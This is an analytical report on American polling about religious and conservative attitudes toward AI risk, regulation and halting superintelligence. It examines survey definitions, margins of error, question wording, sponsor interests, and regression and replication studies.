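# What religious and conservative Americans think about AI risk: the survey evidence

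## Who is being counted, and how polls count them

American pollsters began asking about artificial intelligence in earnest in 2023. They ask whether people worry about it, whether government should regulate it and, more recently, whether companies should stop short of building superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Many pollsters also record respondents' religion, party and past vote, so their data can be used to examine whether religious and conservative Americans form a constituency for restricting AI.

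The Republican Party depends on these voters, and its leaders have mostly tried to keep regulation light. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, recount that Republican leaders twice failed to attach preemption, a federal bar on state AI laws, to must-pass bills. President Trump then signed an executive order telling officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework. This approach is a problem for the party if evangelicals and Trump voters firmly want stricter regulation, but probably not if they only agree with restrictions when a pollster suggests them.

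### The groups

"Evangelical" is the hardest label to define. Most political pollsters ask people whether they are "born-again or evangelical". Lifeway Research, an evangelical survey firm in Nashville, often classifies people by belief instead. To count as evangelical, its respondents must strongly agree that the Bible is their highest authority, that it is very important for them to encourage non-Christians to trust Jesus, that only his death could remove the penalty of sin, and that only those who trust in him alone receive salvation. Other researchers, including Pew Research Center, classify people by denomination.

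These methods pick out different people. Smietana (2017), reporting a Lifeway survey of 1,000 adults, put self-described evangelicals at 24% of the population and evangelicals by belief at 15%. Only 45% of the self-described held all four beliefs, and 69% of people with the beliefs accepted the label. So roughly 10 or 11 adults in 100 met both definitions, out of 28 or 29 who met at least one. The two groups were about equally likely to be Republican or lean Republican (64% and 65%), but 70% of the self-described were white, against 58% of those who qualified by belief. Many Black Protestants hold the beliefs but dislike the word "evangelical". Among African Americans, 49% accepted the term "born again" and 30% accepted "evangelical", so a poll that offers both terms counts more people.

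Counting by belief also has problems. Using the same four statements, Lifeway Research (2015) classed 30% of adults as evangelical in belief, twice the 2017 figure. The true share presumably did not halve in two years, so most of the drop must come from how the surveys were done. About 4% of adults in the 2015 survey strongly agreed with all four statements but did not name a Christian religious preference.

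Barna, a research firm that works mainly for churches, defines a practicing Christian as someone, Catholics included, who identifies with a Christian denomination, attends worship at least monthly and says faith is very important in their life. The "churchgoers" in Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* are Protestants who attend at least once a month, regardless of how important faith is to them. The two firms therefore describe overlapping but different groups, and a difference between their figures may come entirely from whom they surveyed.

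Polls usually count as Catholic anyone who answers "Catholic", whether or not they go to Mass. Catholics are politically divided rather than uniformly conservative. In Pew Research Center's *Religion, partisanship and ideology*, 49% are Republican or lean Republican, and 44% are Democratic or lean Democratic. White and Hispanic Catholics lean in opposite directions, with 60% of white Catholics favoring the Republicans and 54% of Hispanic Catholics favoring the Democrats.

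Political labels also mean different things in different polls. "Republican" may or may not include independents who lean toward the party. "Trump voter" normally means someone who tells the pollster they voted for Trump. A MAGA Republican is one who identifies with the "Make America Great Again" movement, but pollsters word that question differently. Verasight's *MAGA was never most Americans' movement* gives one version, which asks whether respondents consider themselves "part of" the movement, with separate answers for "strongly" and "somewhat". Others ask whether the respondent is a "MAGA supporter". In AlterNet's *Republicans pump the brakes on MAGA as Trump's grip weakens*, Ohio pollsters who compared the two wordings doubted that the difference mattered much. The group's growth matters more. YouGov found that 38% of Republicans took the label in September 2022 and 62% in a later count,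 so a change in "MAGA opinion" between those dates could come entirely from new people taking the label.

People rarely describe themselves as having populist attitudes, so researchers infer these attitudes from agreement with statements that set ordinary people against a self-serving elite. Toscano and Stone instead tested a populist message. They showed voters an unattributed quotation from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, which warned that AI would "install a rich and powerful elite". Agreement with it reflects views of both elites and AI, so it doesn't measure populist attitudes alone.

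These groups overlap a good deal, but less than the phrase "the religious right" suggests. Baptist News Global, drawing on Pew data, reports that 74% of Republicans are Christians and that nearly half of those belong to evangelical denominations, which makes evangelicals over a third of the party. Christianity Today (2025) reports that 28% of the evangelicals in Pew's data are not white and 24% are Democrats or lean Democratic. Majorities of both Protestants and Catholics voted for Trump in 2024, according to Religion News Service's *Pew study finds Trump gained with Catholics, nonwhite Protestants in 2024* (2025).

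Religiosity, meaning how religious a person is regardless of denomination, is closely linked to party only among white Americans. Pew measures it on a scale that combines prayer, belief in God, the importance of religion and attendance at religious services. Among white Americans at the top of the scale, 77% favor the Republicans. Among Black Americans, about three-quarters favor the Democrats at both the top and the bottom. A finding about "religious Americans" therefore partly reflects the views of Black Democrats and shouldn't be read as a finding about conservatives.

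### Worry, rules and a halt

Commentators often conflate three attitudes that a respondent can hold separately. Worry is the expectation that AI will do harm, or a feeling of unease about it. Support for rules is the view that government should regulate AI, for instance by making a company liable when its chatbot harms a child. Support for a halt is the view that some kinds of AI should not exist, or should not exist yet.

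None of these guarantees the next. A conservative may fear AI and also think the federal government would regulate it badly. Someone who happily uses chatbots every day may still want them kept away from children. Most rules assume that development continues, so a person can favor strict rules as an alternative to stopping it. Proposed halts also range from a pause of some months to a ban that lasts until scientists agree the technology is safe, and support for one is weak evidence of support for another.

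Good questionnaires ask about each attitude separately. For *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked one question about AI's effect on the country over ten years and another about whether the government had done too much or too little to regulate it. But Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of this research, that what people think about AI differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. In the database they used, 88% of survey questions measured beliefs and evaluations and only 4% measured emotional responses.

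Poll respondents can understand "AI" differently. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a newsletter analysis, compares an Ipsos question about "products and services using artificial intelligence" with a differently framed one from Pew, and argues that respondents had different things in mind. If one person pictures a shopping recommendation and another pictures superintelligence, even their honest answers may not show a pollster how they disagree.

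### Who answers

Pollsters recruit a probability panel by inviting people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, usually a list of home addresses. An opt-in panel is made up of volunteers who join through advertisements, reward sites or self-enrollment. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three panels of each kind with government statistics. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in panels. For Hispanic adults and adults under 30, the opt-in error was about 11 points.

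Much of that error came from bogus respondents, who click through for the reward and tend to answer "yes" to everything. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, included trap questions in an opt-in survey of 11,114 people. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Dropping everyone who failed a trap question cut the share who habitually answered "yes" from 7% to 1%, but keeping only people who matched a voter file raised it to 12%, because genuine respondents were more likely to withhold their names. Bogus respondents also tend to say they voted for the winner, which matters more for polls of conservatives. In an opt-in poll taken since November 2024, some of the "Trump voters" may be people who did not vote or who are not paying attention to the questions.

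Courtney Kennedy, who oversees methods at Pew Research Center, says in the center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* that opt-in polls can match probability polls in measuring what all adults think about a given topic. Opt-in polls do worst on young adults and on rare behaviors and beliefs. Probability panels also have a weakness, because most people decline to take part. For one wave in June 2026, Pew's *Methodology* (2026) reports a cumulative response rate of 3%: 12% answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those invited agreed to join, 40% of joiners were still active, and 86% of the people sampled for that wave completed it.

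Pollsters use weighting to correct some of the differences between a sample and the population. If evangelicals are 23% of adults but 18% of a sample, the pollster counts each evangelical as about 1.28 people and everyone else as about 0.94. Pew weights on religious affiliation, party and 2024 vote as well as age, race and education. The weighting variables Verasight lists for its MAGA question include neither religion nor party, so nothing in the weights is aimed at correcting a sample with too many or too few evangelicals. Even Pew's weights correct only for how many evangelicals responded, and those who responded may still differ from those who didn't.

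### The error on a subgroup

The margin of error in a press release normally covers the whole sample. Most of the claims at issue here rest on crosstabs, tables that split the answers by group, and there the margin is wider. For a share near one half, at the usual 95% level of confidence, the margin is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of people in the group. With 1,000 respondents that gives ±3.1 points. If 230 of them are evangelicals, the evangelical figure carries about ±6.5 points and the figure for the other 770 about ±3.5.

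The difference between two groups is less certain than either group's figure, because both figures can be off. The two margins of error combine as √(6.5² + 3.5²), or about 7.4 points. Suppose 60% of the evangelicals and 54% of everyone else favor some rule. Chance could produce that six-point gap even if the two groups held identical views, so it wouldn't justify a headline saying evangelicals are more supportive. Nor would it show that the groups agree, since the true gap could be zero or twelve points.

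Weighting widens the margin of error, because a sample in which some people count for more than others behaves like a smaller one. Statisticians measure this with the design effect, and the margin grows by its square root. PRRI, a nonprofit that studies religion and politics, reported a design effect of 1.7 for the survey behind its *New 50-State Survey Finds Majority of Republicans (56%) Qualify as Christian Nationalism* (2026), which multiplies the margin by about 1.3. In the example, that would raise the margin from ±6.5 to about ±8.4 and the gap needed from 7.4 to about 9.6. Some polls have smaller design effects, and larger samples also reduce the margin. Pew's June 2026 wave had 1,513 Republicans and leaners, with a margin of ±2.8 after weighting.

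The formula assumes random selection. Pollsters use it for opt-in panels by convention, but it leaves out errors from self-selection and bogus respondents. A pollster who makes twenty group comparisons on one question should also expect about one gap to look statistically significant by chance, even if no real differences exist.

### What the question does to the answer

Some people agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, measured this bias by writing each question in two opposite versions. Some respondents saw the claim that Pope Francis had endorsed Trump, and others saw the claim that he had not. Without the bias, both versions should yield the same estimate of how many people believe he endorsed Trump. On most of the 53 questions the estimates differed, sometimes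 by 40 or 50 points.

The bias toward agreeing was larger among people who called themselves very conservative, and among strong liberals, than among less ideological people. Hill and Roberts studied rumors and facts, so applying their finding to AI policy is an inference. But if a pollster asks people whether they agree that government should restrict AI, some of the support from very conservative respondents may reflect a general tendency to agree. Less educated respondents also agree more readily, according to Pew Research Center's guide to writing questions, and evangelicals are on average less educated than other Americans. The problem is worst when researchers measure both populist attitudes and support for regulation by agreement, because people who habitually agree score high on both, making the two appear linked even if they are not.

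A forced choice, which makes people pick between two stated positions, removes most of this, but the wording of the positions still affects the answers. In January 2003 Pew found 68% in favor of military action in Iraq, but 43% when the question mentioned that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Neither wording was dishonest, but they produced different results. The sponsor of an AI poll can likewise choose whether a question mentions children's safety or losing to China, and each will bring different considerations to mind.

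### Who pays, and what they want

The Institute for Family Studies (IFS), a think tank concerned with marriage, family life and the welfare of children, openly opposes preemption. Toscano and Stone say they worded their questions as neutrally as possible, but they also accuse Republican leaders of trying to "jam" preemption through Congress. Their sample of almost 6,200 people concentrated on five Republican states and Michigan, alongside a national sample, so readers need to check which one a figure describes. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (Toscano and Bailey, 2025) reports an earlier IFS poll that used YouGov, a commercial firm with an opt-in panel, but using a reputable firm does not make the questions neutral when the client writes them.

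The Future of Life Institute wants the most far-reaching limits. It organized a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems, and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) uses polls to press for government action on severe AI risks, and Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies in Washington for AI safeguards and against preemption.

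A sponsor's view can influence a poll question even when the wording contains no false statement, as a question from AIPI (2025) shows. Before asking whether Congress should make the US AI Safety Institute permanent in law, AIPI told respondents that the institute worked to "maximize AI's benefits while mitigating potential harms" to security, safety and rights. It mentioned no costs or opposing arguments. The result is useful, but it measures support after respondents had heard one side, not what they thought beforehand.

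Critics of such polls also have interests. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), ITIF, a technology think tank that favors light regulation, attacks the polling firm Blue Rose Research for "leading questions and false choices" designed to test Democratic messages on AI. ITIF still concedes that public anxiety about AI is real.

Barna and Lifeway serve churches and do not campaign on AI policy. They ask what churches want to know, such as whether a pastor may use AI to prepare a sermon, so they ask less about regulation and almost nothing about superintelligence.

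Pew says it takes no policy positions. Annenberg is a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, and AP-NORC is a joint venture of the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. Gallup is a commercial firm, and partner organizations pay for some of its AI surveys, so citations of those surveys should name the partner too. None of the four is campaigning on AI, and their national samples mostly come from probability panels. But they seldom ask about halting AI development, and they often publish results by party but not by religion. The advocacy groups have asked more pointed questions, but they have a stake in the answers because they hope to persuade Congress to fear the voters they poll.

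## The 2023 poll that found evangelicals and Trump voters most worried, and later tests of the link with religion

The claim that evangelicals and Trump voters worry about AI more than other Americans goes back to a single poll. The polling company Ipsos (2023) ran it for Reuters from May 9 to 15, 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT came out. Ipsos interviewed 4,415 adults online, including 2,089 Democrats and 1,642 Republicans. Most of the questions were about the debt ceiling and the coming presidential election, and a handful were about AI.

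In one of these, respondents read that "the uncontrollable effects" of AI "could be so harmful that it may risk the future of humankind". Among all adults, 26% strongly agreed and 35% somewhat agreed, for the total of 61% that newspapers reported. Another 22% disagreed and 17% didn't know. Republicans agreed more often than Democrats (67% to 59%).

The figures for Trump voters and evangelicals come from a Reuters story, which Daily Maverick (2023) reprinted. It reported that 70% of 2020 Trump voters agreed, compared with 60% of Biden voters. For evangelicals and other Christians, Reuters gave only the shares who strongly agreed, which were 32% and 24%. The tables Ipsos released have no column for religion and don't show how many evangelicals took part, how Ipsos identified them, or how many agreed in total.

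Business Insider then reported that "Trump supporters and Christians are the most concerned". The claim about Christians is wrong, because the 24% of non-evangelical Christians who strongly agreed is slightly below the 26% for the whole country. If evangelicals are about 23% of adults and other Christians about 40%, then roughly 24% of non-Christians must have strongly agreed too, so non-evangelical Christians answered much like them.

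The gaps are probably too large to be due to chance. Ipsos puts the uncertainty at ±3.0 points for Republicans and ±2.6 for Democrats, which combine to about ±4, half the size of the party gap. If evangelicals made up 23% of the sample, a similar calculation gives a little over ±4 for the eight-point gap between them and other Christians. But these calculations assume a random sample, and the respondents were volunteers. Ipsos drew them from its own panel, partners' panels and "river" sampling, which recruits people while they browse other sites. It weighted the results by party but not by religion.

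### What one statement can show

Ipsos asked the same people several other things about AI, and the answers help to interpret the famous one.

| Response | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about the increased use of AI | 68% | 69% | 75% |
| Agree that people will be unable to control AI's consequences | 67% | 67% | 72% |
| Agree that AI is bad for humanity | 52% | 49% | 58% |
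| Agree that AI may risk the future of humankind | 61% | 59% | 67% |
| Agree that companies replacing workers with AI should pay a penalty | 62% | 70% | 57% |

Republicans were more worried on all four of the first items, by five to nine points. They were thirteen points less likely to want companies to pay a penalty for replacing workers, though a majority still supported it. So even in the poll that gave conservatives a reputation for fearing AI, their greater worry did not come with greater support for every restriction on business.

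The party gaps on AI were also small by the standards of American politics. In the same survey, 83% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats were concerned about a surge in immigration, while 57% of Republicans and 79% of Democrats were concerned that gun violence might hurt or kill them or their families. Republicans weren't more worried than Democrats about everything, and AI was not yet a partisan issue.

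A more serious problem is that the agree-or-disagree questions included only critical statements about AI, so respondents had no chance to agree that AI would do humanity good. Hill and Roberts measured a bias toward agreeing, which suggests that some of the 61% would also have agreed with the opposite statement. In the same poll's debt-ceiling questions, some respondents did agree with opposing statements. Among Republicans, 69% agreed that Congress should refuse to raise the ceiling without spending cuts, and 39% agreed that Congress should raise it without conditions. These add up to 108%, so at least 8% of Republicans must have agreed with both. Among Democrats, the figures were 42% and 68%, so at least 10% must have agreed with both.

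Since the minimum is about the same in both parties, habitual agreement probably didn't create the party gap on AI. It's harder to rule out for evangelicals, because the same calculation can't be done without a breakdown by religion. Some people also tend to choose the ends of a scale. Reuters reported only strong agreement, so evangelicals and other Christians may have agreed at similar rates overall, with evangelicals more likely to agree strongly.

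Because the statement uses the words "could" and "may", people can also honestly agree with it whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 90%. Business Insider reported that 61% believe AI "poses an existential threat to humanity", which is much stronger than what people agreed to. The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes toward AI and other minds, used blunter wording in its 2023 AIMS survey, in which 48% were concerned that AI is "likely to cause human extinction".

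The Reuters/Ipsos question shows that in May 2023 most Americans did not dismiss the idea of AI endangering humanity when a pollster raised it, and that Republicans dismissed it no more than Democrats did. That was useful to know, since one might have expected people who distrust regulation to dismiss the danger. The question can't show whether respondents had thought about the danger before, how likely they considered it, or what they wanted anyone to do about it. It also can't show that religion had anything to do with the evangelicals' answers.

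### Separating religion from everything else

Evangelicals differ from other Americans in more than their faith. They are more Republican and on average less educated, and either fact might explain an unusual answer about AI. Researchers try to separate such influences with a regression, which in this case is an equation for predicting how worried a person is:

$$\text{concern} = a + b_1(\text{religiosity}) + b_2(\text{age}) + b_3(\text{sex}) + b_4(\text{education}) + b_5(\text{party}) + \dots$$

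A computer picks the values of *a* and the *b*s that bring the equation's predictions as close as possible to people's answers. The number $b_1$, called a coefficient, is then the estimated difference in concern between two people who are one step apart in religiosity but have the same age, sex, education and party (the "controls"). Each coefficient has a standard error, which measures how much it would vary from sample to sample. Researchers usually treat a coefficient as evidence of a real difference when it is at least twice its standard error.

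A researcher can only control for what the survey measured, and can also control for too much. If going to church makes people more conservative, and being conservative makes them wary of AI, then holding politics constant hides part of the effect of going to church. The equation also doesn't show which of these came first.

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, ran an early regression of this kind on a YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults from June 2018, well before chatbots were popular. They predicted support for developing AI from age, sex, race, education, employment, income, party, religion and experience with computing. People with no religious affiliation were more supportive than Christians by 0.16 standard deviations (standard error 0.05), a small difference equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile of support to about the 56th. Being a born-again Christian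 made no further detectable difference (−0.04, standard error 0.06). Programming experience was associated with 0.30 more support, about twice the difference for having no religion, and Democrats were 0.20 more supportive than Republicans.

Zhang and Dafoe also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost every economically relevant task better than the typical person. This is closer to what worries people about superintelligence, and religion did not predict people's answers. The coefficients were 0.09 for having no religion and −0.07 for being born-again, each with a standard error of 0.06. Nor did religion predict how important people thought it was for governments and companies to manage a list of AI problems carefully. In 2018, secular Americans were a bit keener on AI than Christians were, and evangelicals looked like other Christians. One would not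 expect this if evangelical belief itself made people fear AI, though the survey did find a party difference in the expected direction. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) likewise linked conservatism to reluctance about specific uses of AI, such as driverless cars and medical diagnosis.

Religion mattered more in a newer survey. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, questioned 1,330 adults from an opt-in panel in May 2024. They asked how worried people were, from 1 to 7, about eight possible outcomes of AI, and averaged the answers. Each step up a seven-point scale of religiosity went with a 0.08-point rise in average worry (standard error 0.02), with sex, race, education, income, party, use of AI and views on science held constant. That is a difference of about half a point between people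 who are not at all religious and people who are very religious. The gap between men and women was about a quarter of a point. Neither Republicans nor Democrats stood out as more or less worried.

But the same religious respondents were no less willing to see AI developed. The coefficient for support was −0.01, and for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks it was 0.01, both indistinguishable from zero. Religious people were more troubled by the scenarios Palm and colleagues described without being more opposed to the technology, perhaps because of what those scenarios were. None of the eight outcomes was human extinction. They included a robot treating the respondent's cancer, robots caring for the elderly, and kindergarten children who learn to read from robot kittens and come to prefer them to people. A person might find all of that distasteful on religious grounds and still want AI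 to advance.

A careful reader might not rely heavily on the 0.08 coefficient, because Palm and colleagues' results table has no coefficient for age. Older Americans tend to be more religious, so some of the apparent effect of religion may be due to age. But the model also controls for trust in science, which religion may well influence, and that would make the coefficient too small. These errors work in opposite directions, and the published table doesn't show which is larger.

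The link with policy is clearer in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which covers a narrower subject. It surveyed AI researchers and members of the public about AI systems that might have experiences of their own, such as feelings. In the public sample, more religious people were more likely to want such systems regulated now and more likely to want bans. People further to the right were less likely to want regulation now and more likely to want the government to do nothing. Religion and conservatism were therefore linked to opposite views on regulation, which matters for anyone counting on religious conservatives to support it. Among the AI researchers, the more religious were more in favor of governments encouraging these systems, so being religious doesn't always go with wanting to stop them.

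*God or the Machine?* (2026) found that more religious people were more anxious about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, and had more negative attitudes to it in a sample of 411 religious Americans. The American study tested three explanations: that religious people hold less progressive moral views, that they believe God made humans in his own image, and that they dislike humans "playing God". The paper concludes that social identity and moral objections to interfering with nature may both contribute to religious people's wariness of AI. Everyone in the American sample was religious, so the result compares devout Americans with less devout ones, not with secular ones.

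Exposure to AI may also weaken religious belief. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, randomly assigned 1,400 people to read about three advances in either AI or other sciences. Those who read about AI reported weaker religious conviction afterward. Palm and colleagues found that people who use AI worry about it less. If contact with AI also makes people less religious, then religious people will look more worried in a survey even if their religion didn't cause any worry.

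### Religious people who ask chatbots for advice

Some evidence suggests that religious people are more open to AI. Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September, having registered their predictions in advance. They asked how often people sought moral advice from a chatbot and, as a measure of religious behavior, how often they prayed and attended services, all on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more).

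In both studies, each step up in religious behavior was associated with a score 0.30 points higher on the advice scale (95% range 0.18 to 0.42 in both), after controls for age, education, income, social status and politics. The coefficients for self-rated religiousness were smaller, at 0.25 and 0.20, but in the same direction. Getting nearly the same result twice is reassuring, although the samples are small and come from Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and the controls don't include sex or race.

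Zheng and colleagues also asked how often people took moral advice from thirteen sources that were neither religious nor AI. This accounted for 81% of the link between religious behavior and asking chatbots for moral advice in the first study and 66% in the second. Devout people ask chatbots about right and wrong more often mainly because they seek moral advice more often in general. In the second study, the link was stronger among people who had better access to other sources of advice, so there's little sign that they turned to chatbots because they had no one else to ask.

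There is also some evidence that more religious people trust chatbots more. In the first study, they were more inclined to see chatbots as trusted moral authorities, even after controlling for other factors. In the second, the coefficient for this link fell to 0.07 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

All of this is compatible with Palm and colleagues' findings, since a person can ask a chatbot whether to forgive a brother and still fear what AI will do to the country. Church surveys show the same mixture. In Barna's survey, 48% of practicing Christians trust AI to help them grow spiritually, according to Christianity Daily's *Half of practicing Christians trust AI for spiritual growth*. In Lifeway Research's poll, 67% of churchgoers with evangelical beliefs worry about AI's influence on Christianity, according to Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI's impact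 on Christianity*. Results from abroad are also mixed. *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students*, which covers Poland and the United Kingdom, describes more religious people as readier to trust AI, in contrast to the Chilean result.

### Does thinking about God make people trust AI?

Experiments can test cause in a way that regressions can't, because researchers assign treatments at random. *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reported a series of experiments in which thinking about God made people more willing to take AI recommendations on films, financial products, dental treatments and romantic partners. Cutright told the Fuqua School of Business, in *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, that the idea came from a similarity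 between AI and religion, which people often see as diminishing the role of humans.

Karataş and Cutright added data on 53,563 people in 21 countries and their use of robo-advisors, which are automated services that give investment advice. These data fit the theory, but they are only correlations.

The experiments did not replicate well. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, reran the five online experiments, following the original procedures closely. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists this attempt as a failure in its replication atlas, under the entry for *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*. The entry gives effect sizes of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for the first four studies, on a scale where 0 means no relationship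 and 1 a perfect one. An effect of 0.03 would explain about a tenth of one percent of the variation in people's answers.

Moore and colleagues did not attempt the other three experiments, and they say they can't identify why the published effects failed to reappear. In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) suggested two possible reasons: participants may not have done the task meant to make them think about God, or their existing opinions of AI may have affected the results. Both are reasonable to check, but we probably can't learn much about evangelicals in general from an effect that disappears when participants are a little less diligent or start with different opinions. Even a solid result would only have shown how a brief exercise affects people's willingness to accept a film recommendation, which is very different from how a lifetime of belief affects their views on whether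 AI endangers humanity.

### The missing religious breakdown

In the regressions, more religious Americans seem somewhat more uneasy about AI than otherwise similar people, at least in Palm and colleagues' survey, but the difference is modest and doesn't extend to opposing AI development. None of these researchers tested whether evangelicals are more likely than comparable Americans to expect a catastrophe, which is the question the 2023 poll raised. Only Zhang and Dafoe singled out born-again Christians, and they did so in 2018.

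National pollsters that already record religion could fill the gap with little extra work. But Pew, Gallup, AP-NORC and Annenberg usually don't break down their AI results by religion, and the headline figures from AIMS cover the country as a whole. Claims about evangelicals and AI catastrophe therefore still usually rely on Reuters' 32% and 24%, more than three years after Ipsos collected them.

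Another gap is Christian nationalism, the belief that the United States should be Christian in its laws and identity. Zhang and Dafoe measured religious affiliation, Palm and colleagues measured how religious people felt, and Zheng and colleagues measured prayer and attendance as well, but none of them included Christian nationalism in their statistical models. It might matter more than any of these measures for views on AI policy, because it concerns what people want the government to do.

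## What practicing Christians and churchgoers say about AI

Polling firms that work for churches have asked Christians about AI in more detail than the national pollsters. In November 2025, Barna surveyed 1,514 American adults online and reported practicing Christians' answers separately. In December, it surveyed 442 Protestant pastors. The main results appear in Barna's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat*.

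| Share who agree | Practicing Christians | All adults | Protestant pastors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is making the world a better place | 62% | 53% | 55% |
| AI is improving my life | 66% | 53% | 59% |
| AI is a threat | 57% | 57% | 72% |

Practicing Christians were more hopeful about AI than adults overall and equally likely to call it a threat. The gap in hope is wider than the table suggests, because "all adults" includes practicing Christians. Barna doesn't say how many practicing Christians it interviewed, but if they were a quarter of the sample, about 50% of other adults thought AI was making the world better. That is twelve points lower than among practicing Christians, and chance could account for about six of those points. In a later release, Barna gives margins of error of ±2.0 points for adults and ±2.8 for pastors. These are too small, since the usual formula gives ±2.5 and ±4.7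 even before adjusting for weighting.

The identical 57% could be consistent with the 2023 Reuters story, despite seeming to conflict with its finding that evangelicals were more likely than other Christians to agree strongly that AI may endanger humanity. Barna's practicing Christians include Catholics and mainline Protestants, so evangelicals could be more worried than the group's average. Barna also asked whether AI is "a threat" without saying to what, so people who fear for their jobs could agree, as could people who fear for humanity's survival.

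### The grid of opportunity and risk

Barna gave each respondent two scores. The opportunity score combines the first two statements in the table. The risk score combines "AI is a threat" with a statement that AI creates more problems than it solves, which 53% of practicing Christians agreed with. Barna then sorted respondents into four groups by whether each score was high or low. The "high opportunity, high risk" group includes 19% of practicing Christians, 10% of non-practicing Christians and 7% of people with no faith.

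Barna concludes that "the same people are holding competing assessments at once". That's true of some of them, but 81% of practicing Christians fall in the other three cells. The cut-off for "high" also seems to be strict. Across the country 57% call AI a threat, yet Barna counts only 38% of Gen Z, 34% of Millennials, 17% of Gen X and 6% of Boomers as seeing high risk. Someone with mild hopes and mild fears probably doesn't make it into the cell. Simple arithmetic gives another measure of mixed feelings. If 62% of practicing Christians say AI improves the world and 57% say it is a threat, at least 19% must say both, and as many as 57% might. (It is a coincidence that the minimum equals the share in the cell.)

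This group includes 18% of Gen Z and 20% of Millennials but only 2% of Boomers, and Barna accepts that age and exposure to AI may explain the pattern as well as religion does. In their personal lives, 44% of practicing Christians use AI often or very often, compared with 31% of all adults and 29% of non-practicing Christians. Barna hasn't published a comparison of practicing Christians with other people of the same age who use AI equally often, so nobody outside the firm can tell how much of the difference is due to religion.

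A respondent who strongly agrees with everything will land in the grid's "high on both" cell and will also qualify more easily as a practicing Christian. Barna used quotas to match the population on age, sex, race, region, education and income, but doesn't say how it recruited people. If it used an opt-in panel, careless respondents could account for some of the overlap between devotion and mixed feelings, especially among the young, for whom Pew found such panels least accurate.

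### Gloo's stake in the answers

Barna describes the research as a partnership with Gloo, a Colorado technology company that sells software and services to churches. In its accounts for the quarter that ended in October 2025, Gloo reports that it bought 49% of Barna, along with a majority of the votes, in February 2025. It also reports that it has the power to direct Barna's main activities, including its research, and that Barna depends mainly on Gloo for finance. Gloo agreed to buy $2 million of services from Barna over two years. The press release in which Gloo (2025) announced a "strategic investment" in Barna described Barna as independent.

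Gloo sells AI tools to churches, so it has a direct interest in whether they adopt AI. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S‑1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus for investors, describes tools that write church content and a chat assistant trained on a congregation's own material. The prospectus also lists Barna among the subsidiaries that help clients with "targeting, messaging and effectiveness". After Barna released figures on pastors' distrust of AI for interpreting the Bible, a Gloo executive told Baptist Press that pastors should "choose tools that are aligned to God's word", according to Religion Unplugged's *Most Pastors Wary Of AI To Interpret Scripture, But Still Use Technology*.

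None of this shows that Gloo altered a result, and Barna did publish the finding that 72% of pastors call AI a threat. But a company selling "values-aligned" AI can benefit from both positive and negative attitudes toward AI, because Christians who like AI are potential customers and Christians who distrust ordinary chatbots have a reason to buy a Christian one. The ownership probably matters most in deciding which questions Barna asks. Gloo benefits from learning whether churchgoers would trust AI with their spiritual growth, but has little commercial reason to ask whether they want the government to stop anyone from building AI.

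### Devout Americans before and after 2024

The annual survey by the American Bible Society, a charity that promotes Bible reading, provides a check on Barna's findings. It uses a probability panel run by NORC, so it doesn't depend on volunteers. NORC interviewed 2,506 adults in January 2024. *New Study Indicates More Fear than Hope in Regard to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that practicing Christians were more likely than the public to expect AI's bad results to outweigh the good. The same was true of the "Scripture engaged", the society's term for people who use the Bible often and say it shapes their lives.

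Two years later the order had reversed. NORC interviewed 2,649 adults in January 2026, and K-LOVE's *New Data* (2026), which carries the society's announcement, reports that the Scripture engaged were now more optimistic than other people about the benefits of using AI. This agrees with Barna's survey from two months earlier, so devout Americans' greater hopefulness probably isn't just a result of Barna's sample or its owner. But the announcement doesn't give the size of the difference, and optimism about "using AI" is narrower than the 2024 question of whether good or bad results will prevail. Devout people could have come to find chatbots useful without changing their minds about where AI is heading.

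Opposition to AI in sermon preparation also fell, from 37% to 32% of all adults. The drop is probably real in samples this large, but most of those who stopped opposing it became neutral or unsure rather than approving.

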